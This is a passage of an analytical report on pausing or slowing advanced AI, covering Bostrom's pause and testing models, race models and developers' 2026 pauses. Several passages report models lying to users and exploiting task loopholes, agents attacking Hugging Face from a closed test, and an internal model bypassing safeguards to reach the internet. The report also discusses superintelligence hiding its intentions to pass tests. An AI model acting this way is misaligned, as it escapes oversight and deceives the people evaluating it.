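Bostrom describes how a temporary pause could go on indefinitely. People might think "not today" each time the launch date arrives, like a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. This could happen even if nobody was inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait for decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons for delay will have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single dominant country or an international body controlled the timing.

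The next table uses the example again, with a loss of 4 points from delay. For each problem on its own, it shows how likely the problem can be before launching today becomes the better choice.

| What could go wrong | Waiting is better if the chance is below |
|---|---|
| A dangerous system passes the test | 43% |
| The builder launches although the system failed | 43% |
| The wait turns into a permanent ban | 19% |

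A permanent ban is the bigger problem here because it loses 31 points when the system is safe, whereas wrongly launching a dangerous system after the wait loses only 14. This comparison depends on how bad a catastrophe is. If a catastrophe scores −100 instead of 0, perhaps because later generations count, launching today is worth only 45 points on average. Even a permanent ban would then be better, so the risk that a pause will become permanent would be no reason to launch now.

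### A pause once the system exists

The slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" comes from a model in which Bostrom separates the years before anyone has a system ready to launch from any pause afterwards. In this model, safety research speeds up once the system is ready, because researchers can then test it under controlled conditions and use it in their work. It slows again once they have solved the easier problems.

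In one version, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for 3.6 months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five more years, and 2 per cent after that. Almost half the risk is gone after 1.3 years, but the following five years remove less than a quarter of the remainder. The figures for the best pauses in the table are Bostrom's, and the risks at launch follow from his assumed rates. He also assumes a 3 per cent discount rate, some aversion to risk, and that life after launch is twice as good as life today.

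| Risk when the system is ready | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 40% |

Every pause in the table ends exactly when one of the periods of faster progress ends. So the pauses are short largely because Bostrom assumes that fast progress will be brief. His reasons for expecting a burst of progress are plausible, but nobody has had such a system to study, and the lengths and rates are guesses.

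He also asks whether people should hurry to build the system. Suppose it is ten years away, launching today would carry a 50 per cent risk, and research lowers that risk by 5 per cent a year until the system is ready. If people can't change the date, they should pause for 1.3 years when it arrives and launch at a risk of about 16 per cent. If they could have the system today, then under the model they should take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at 26 per cent. They would accept ten extra points of risk to get the benefits ten years sooner. But in the model, the burst of progress is equally large whether or not ten years of preparation came before it. If researchers need that preparation to make good use of the system, hurrying is less attractive.

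The world could also become more dangerous during the pause. Bostrom thinks systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise death rates quickly, through new weapons or war, than to lower them quickly, because new medicines need trials and time to reach people. If death rates doubled once the system was ready, the best pause for a system with an 80 per cent risk would shorten from 6.3 years to 2.6.

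### A policy instead of a date

In Bostrom's testing model, unlike in the cases so far, people don't know the risk when they choose a pause. The starting risk is equally likely to be any of the seven values, from 1 to 99 per cent, that he uses elsewhere. Researchers test the system each time their work cuts the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails the test equals its risk at that moment. After each result, people update their estimate of the risk and either launch or keep working.

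The best plan is therefore a policy for what to do after each possible series of results, rather than a fixed launch date. With the rates of progress given above, people following the best policy launch after 1.4 years on average if the true initial risk was 1 per cent, and after 8.9 years if it was 99 per cent.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the average wait. In this version it raises the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. When progress in the five later years is 10 per cent a year instead of 5, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. People are better off in both cases because they wait longer for the systems that need it.

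The gains are small, at most 3.6 per cent of expected welfare in the eight versions Bostrom reports. He attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. At the rates above, researchers would run only about four tests in six years. A system with a starting risk of 50 per cent would have about a 41 per cent chance of passing the first two, compared with 93 per cent for a system starting at 5 per cent. If people initially thought these two risks equally likely, two passes would lower the probability that they had the more dangerous system only from 50 to about 31 per cent.

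Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. Several would make the wait more dangerous. Work could move underground or to less careful countries. An exemption for national security could push it into the military, which would have less public oversight and more interest in weapons. Countries could cheat on a treaty, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. Chips and algorithms could keep improving while governments held back AI systems, making progress explosive when the pause ended. The world would also stay exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might have reduced.

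Other failures would make people less able to act on what they learned. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse another when they needed one. If governments ignored warnings and no disaster followed, those who gave the warnings would lose credibility. Badly designed rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork. A bitter campaign could radicalise some supporters and lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers.

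Bostrom calls many of these outcomes quite plausible but doesn't estimate their probabilities, so the length of the list is little evidence of the strength of the case. Avoiding some of the failures also makes others more likely. Stricter enforcement would make it harder for work to continue elsewhere, but it would increase the risk of permanent prohibition and excessive state control. Bostrom acknowledges this trade-off and mentions that campaigns for a pause could do some good even if they failed, for example by bringing more money to safety research.

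He most favours a pause in which a leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But the lead is a few months at most, too short for most of the pauses in the table. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

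### The case for a long halt

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, asks people to stop much earlier. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and kept under control, and strong public support for building it. More than 70,000 people have signed it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the signatories. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64 per cent agreed and 5 per cent supported the status quo.

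The Statement keeps the choice open because it would end the prohibition once there was scientific consensus that the system was safe and the public supported building it. The consensus would serve the same purpose as a test result. Requiring public support answers the objection about consent, and people could withhold their support even if every scientist thought the system was safe.

The Statement doesn't specify how much agreement makes a consensus. The sceptics and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project remained far apart after eight weeks of debate, so the prohibition might last long after the evidence justified lifting it. Supporters of the prohibition can answer that scientists reached a consensus on smoking and lung cancer despite determined efforts to create doubt. But those scientists had decades of data on smokers, and nobody can collect such data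 on superintelligence before it exists.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how a prohibition could work. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. Under their draft agreement, published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training any AI system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was trained with about four times the limit. People could keep using existing systems, and the draft exempts specialised ones such as self-driving cars.

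The coalition would also track down AI chips and ban any group of more than 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. It would restrict research too, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, developers would need less than a two-hundredth as much after five years, and home computers might eventually be enough.

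Scher and colleagues admit that their plan has serious drawbacks. People would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could misuse their new powers over chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". They also concede that the political will doesn't exist and that the agreement might fail. Leaders might one day have to either let a secret project build superintelligence first or abandon the agreement and build it themselves.

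They still think the alternative is worse. For instance, they answer the worry about authoritarian rule by arguing that a private company will otherwise probably build superintelligence, which could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close and developers can control it, but weaker if several rivals would have similar systems, because none could then rule alone.

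Scher and colleagues want to be ready for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe. They grant that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but leaders could end a long halt early if the problem turned out to be easier than expected. Before lifting the halt, leaders might require safety researchers to have a record of several years' success and to agree that their methods work.

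For people now alive, however, delaying a launch by thirty years would lose about 20 to 50 points by the same calculation, far more than the 10 that the test is worth. The case for such a long halt therefore depends on counting later generations, on large improvements in safety, or on keeping people alive in the meantime. Specialised medical AI might help keep them alive. If death rates had already fallen as far as Bostrom expects superintelligence to reduce them, his best pause for a system with an 80 per cent risk would rise from 6.3 to 18 years, and to 34 if people also discounted the future by 1.5 per cent a year instead of 3.

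### Stop before building, or after?

In Bostrom's model, the pause comes once the system exists, but in their draft agreement Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once such a system existed, governments would have to control everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train another. Scher and colleagues also warn that chips are spreading and that states may build secret facilities. Waiting could therefore make it impossible to stop later.

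In Bostrom's model, all the danger comes at launch, so keeping a finished system in a laboratory adds no risk. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a closed test, which casts doubt on this assumption. Suppose that keeping a finished superintelligence for study carried a 3 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophic escape. For a system with an 80 per cent risk, the first 1.3 years of study would still be well worth it, because they would remove 38 percentage points of risk and add about 4. Five more years would remove only about 9 points and add about 14. The escape rate is invented, but any substantial rate favours either a shorter pause after building the system or more safety work beforehand.

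### Are today's tests good enough?

Tests can already reveal dangerous behaviour. Scher and colleagues cite models that lied to users or exploited loopholes in their tasks, although their developers had tried to prevent it. Developers learned something important about their agents from the Hugging Face attack while people could still stop the agents. Such failures can justify more work before a launch, even if nobody can calculate an exact probability of extinction from them.

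A passed test is harder to learn from than a failed one. Häggström argues that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its intentions, or even how intelligent it is. Bostrom's testing model leaves out this possibility. In the model, a system with a 50 per cent risk fails half its tests, but a system that could recognise a test might pass them all. If safe and dangerous systems were equally likely to pass, people would learn nothing from a pass, and a delay to collect passes would lead to deaths without any benefit.

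In the example with a 4-point loss, waiting for the test is better than launching today only if a dangerous system has less than a 43 per cent chance of passing. Nobody can justifiably claim that the chance is that low for superintelligence, since developers can currently run their tests only on weaker systems. Failing today's tests is therefore a good reason to delay a system, but passing them is a poor reason to launch it. Work on tests that a system can't recognise could make waiting worthwhile. If it cut a dangerous system's chance of passing from 60 to 20 per cent, the value of waiting would rise from 71.3 points to 74.1, compared with 72.5 for launching today.

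## Do a single developer's reasons differ from humanity's?

So far, this report has mostly treated humanity as a single decision-maker. In practice, a few companies decide whether to train the next system, and each has to take into account what the others will do.

Suppose that a launch by a careful developer carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and one by its less careful rival carries a 20 per cent risk. A successful launch is worth 100 points and a catastrophe is worth 0. If nobody builds for now, the risk from AI is close to zero and people can still build later, and this outcome is worth 90 points. If the rival is certain to go ahead, the expected value is 85 points if the careful developer builds first and 80 if it holds back, so it should build. But if both held back, the outcome would be worth 90.

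The rival can reason the same way if it believes it is the careful one. Each then believes it has sufficient reason to build, although together they have decisive reason not to.

The developer's reasons conflict with humanity's only if a joint halt is worth more than 85 points. If halting meant never having advanced AI, and that were worth only 60 points, the careful launch would be the best outcome for everyone.

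Profit can widen the gap between a developer's reasons and humanity's. If winning is worth another 8 points to the developer, building scores 93 for it even when the rival would have held back, so the developer builds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, the contest with rivals, and the harm a disaster would also do to people outside the firm. A developer who says that someone else will build it anyway is citing only the contest with rivals.

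### Someone else will build it anyway

That argument needs three premises: a rival is coming, the rival is less careful, and the developer's own work doesn't speed the rival up.

Building can be the better choice even if the rival isn't certain to build. If the rival has a probability q of building when the careful developer holds back, holding back is worth 90 − 10q, compared with 85 for building, so the developer should build only if q is above 50 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few organisations can afford to train a leading system, though, so the number of serious rivals is much smaller. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's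 estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These short leads are good evidence that rivals could build advanced AI soon, but weaker evidence that they would if the leaders stopped.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice. He thinks the risk depends on how developers train and test their systems and whether they are willing to hold them back. He founded Anthropic believing that a careful company could lower the overall risk. Care plausibly makes a difference, but a company is a poor judge of its own care, and two companies can't each be more careful than the other. A small advantage also leaves little room for error. If the careful developer's launch carried a 19 per cent risk instead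 of 15, it should build only if the rival was more than 90 per cent likely to build. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

The premise about speed is the weakest of the three. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a model by Carlsmith in which AI is safe as long as developers keep its capabilities within the range that safety research has made manageable. Racing makes developers less willing to stop at the edge of that range and gives researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability before the next arrives.

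How much this matters depends on how fast safety research moves. Suppose the careful developer's work brings its launch forward. If research lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year, launching about five and a half years sooner would raise the risk from 15 to 20 per cent and cancel the advantage. If research lowers the risk by 25 per cent a year, launching one year sooner would do the same.

Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but argues that a careful company starts a "race to the top", in which others copy its safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also encouraging others to race to superintelligence. He points out that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example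 from second place, though less effectively. A company that did so would presumably speed up the field less, so Amodei's argument is a stronger case for having a careful company than for having it lead.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds first. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

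A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss are equal when s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives

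s = μ/(en).

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 1, so that the largest possible lead in ability helps a team as much as dropping every precaution. If μ is at least en, teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any ability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
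| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk in every column. More teams also raise it, though they can lower it if ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that has taken a gamble. The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about ability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts its safety. When all abilities are public, the leader cuts its safety if the runner-up is close behind. With enmity at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

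The high-enmity rows are hard to believe as a description of people, since few employees would be as upset by a competitor's success as by a disaster that might kill them. They may fit a company that cares only about its own profits. Some team also always builds the AI in this model, so we can use it to explain why racing is dangerous but not to determine whether the teams could stop together.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that option. Two firms choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to the fastest possible development, and the danger depends on how far the leader has gone beyond a safety threshold that research gradually raises. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are equilibria, because each firm races if it expects the other to race and slows down if it expects the other to slow down. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience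 all favour pacing. But the racing equilibrium remains even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can, so research may not end a race unless the firms also come to expect restraint from each other.

By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the prospect of a larger catastrophe wouldn't slow anyone down. If the catastrophe would harm both racers equally and is just as likely whoever wins, it cancels out when each racer compares winning with losing. A racer who thinks this way has left out the possibility that both will hold back.

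The models also support different policies on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance of capabilities safest, whereas *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The results probably differ because teams in the older model choose once and can't respond to one another, but firms trying to hold each other to a slower pace need to see whether a rival has sped up. For companies that already know roughly how capable they are, openness looks better unless enmity is very high.

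### Complicity

Some people will reply that a developer who launches a deadly system has killed everyone, whatever its rival would have done. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, an unemployed chemist, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and do more harm. Williams thought it far from obvious that George should accept, because each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do.

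If the premises about the rival are true, though, refusing raises the risk to eight billion people by five percentage points, which amounts to 400 million expected deaths. That is a great deal to accept to avoid being complicit. But the premises are guesses about a competitor, while the developer knows that it would be the one launching its own system. The worry about complicity is therefore a good reason to demand strong evidence for the premises.

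Amodei doesn't seem to treat the rival as the only reason to build AI either. He believes people can build it safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If the rival were the only reason, Anthropic should continue even then, as long as the rival's AI would be riskier, since a 50 per cent risk is better than a 60 per cent one. His promise makes sense if stopping would persuade others to stop, or if there are risks a developer may not impose even to prevent a larger one.

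Häggström fears that Amodei's view of his own role could lead him to launch superintelligence without asking the rest of humanity. A developer can answer that its rival wouldn't ask either. That may make its own launch the lesser wrong, but the rest of humanity still wouldn't have consented to it.

### What the group ought to do

In an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies, yet both clearly act wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Developers who race each other to a dangerous launch may be acting wrongly for the same reason.

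A single company can argue that someone else will build advanced AI if it doesn't, because it has no choice but to work around its rivals' decisions. Developers as a group can't make that argument, since the group includes everyone who might build it, and the rivals' decisions are among the group's own choices.

Even if humanity should stop developing advanced AI, it doesn't follow that any one company should. Suppose five people together could lift a car off a child, but four refuse. The fifth should do whatever helps most given that the others won't lift, such as running for a jack, rather than try to lift the car alone. Likewise, the industry as a whole may be acting wrongly while a careful company does the best it can.

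But first she should ask the other four to help. A developer that says it builds only because its rivals do has accepted that a joint halt would be better, so it should offer to stop if they stop, and help make that promise verifiable. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a five-step scheme in which developers test their systems for dangerous abilities and pause together when a system fails.

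To test Amodei's sincerity, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. Only the first reason depends on a rival. If the other two are enough on their own, he would build AI even without a rival, and he has to defend that choice on its merits.

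Developers can reply that rivals may refuse an agreement or secretly break it. This is a serious problem, but it is a reason to work on inspection rather than a reason not to try. A developer might also say that it can negotiate while it builds, but building may undermine the negotiations. In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that are level with each other pause only if they have not gone too far past the safety threshold. Otherwise they race. A company that plans to seek an agreement later may therefore find that no firm still has enough reason to keep one.

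### What developers did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces in part. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

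Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down how fast they improve their models. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the systems of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that democracies then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, which it could do alone.

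Sam Altman agreed that the field needed to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman's promise is some evidence that companies copy one another's safety measures, as Amodei hopes they will. But Mowshowitz says the evaluators haven't received full employee-like access, partly because companies want to protect their secrets.

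Both companies also held back some work without waiting for a general agreement. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position. In November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the field before using it to improve the abilities of later models.

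These delays show that competition doesn't rule out every unilateral pause, but they are short. If research lowers a 15 per cent risk by 5 per cent a year, a six-week delay would lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. At 70 per cent a year, the fastest rate in Bostrom's example, the same delay would lower it by about two points. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had also released two new leading models earlier in November.

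On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence, which developers could raise as safety methods improve. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. But OpenAI's refusal might not preserve that control if a less scrupulous company would then build superintelligence. This helps explain why OpenAI also asked for common standards, so that careful companies don't fall behind.

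Companies may not be free to agree on a slowdown on their own, because competition law could treat it as collusion. UA.News reports this concern and says that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei suggests limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Until governments grant such exemptions, part of a company's duty to seek an agreement is to lobby for permission to make one.

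### Who is choosing?

The same facts can therefore be decisive for one chooser and not for another. A careful developer should build if it is certain its rival will build, but if it thinks the rival has only a 40 per cent chance of building, it should hold back, by 86 points to 85. A body that could stop both developers should do so. These verdicts are consistent because each chooser controls different things. But this means that even if a particular company should build advanced AI, it doesn't follow that advanced AI should be built.

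A law can bring a company's reasons into line with humanity's by restraining its rivals. In the example, once the careful developer knows that its rival must hold back too, waiting becomes the best option for the developer as well as for humanity, unless the profit from winning outweighs the difference. Amodei wants legislation partly for this reason. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his view that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

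American companies bound by American law would still compete with Chinese companies, much as they now compete with one another. Amodei opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow sensible precautions. If Amodei is right that the lead is 6 to 12 months, American companies under a common rule could wait about that long before Chinese developers caught up. To wait longer without losing the lead, they would need China to hold back as well.
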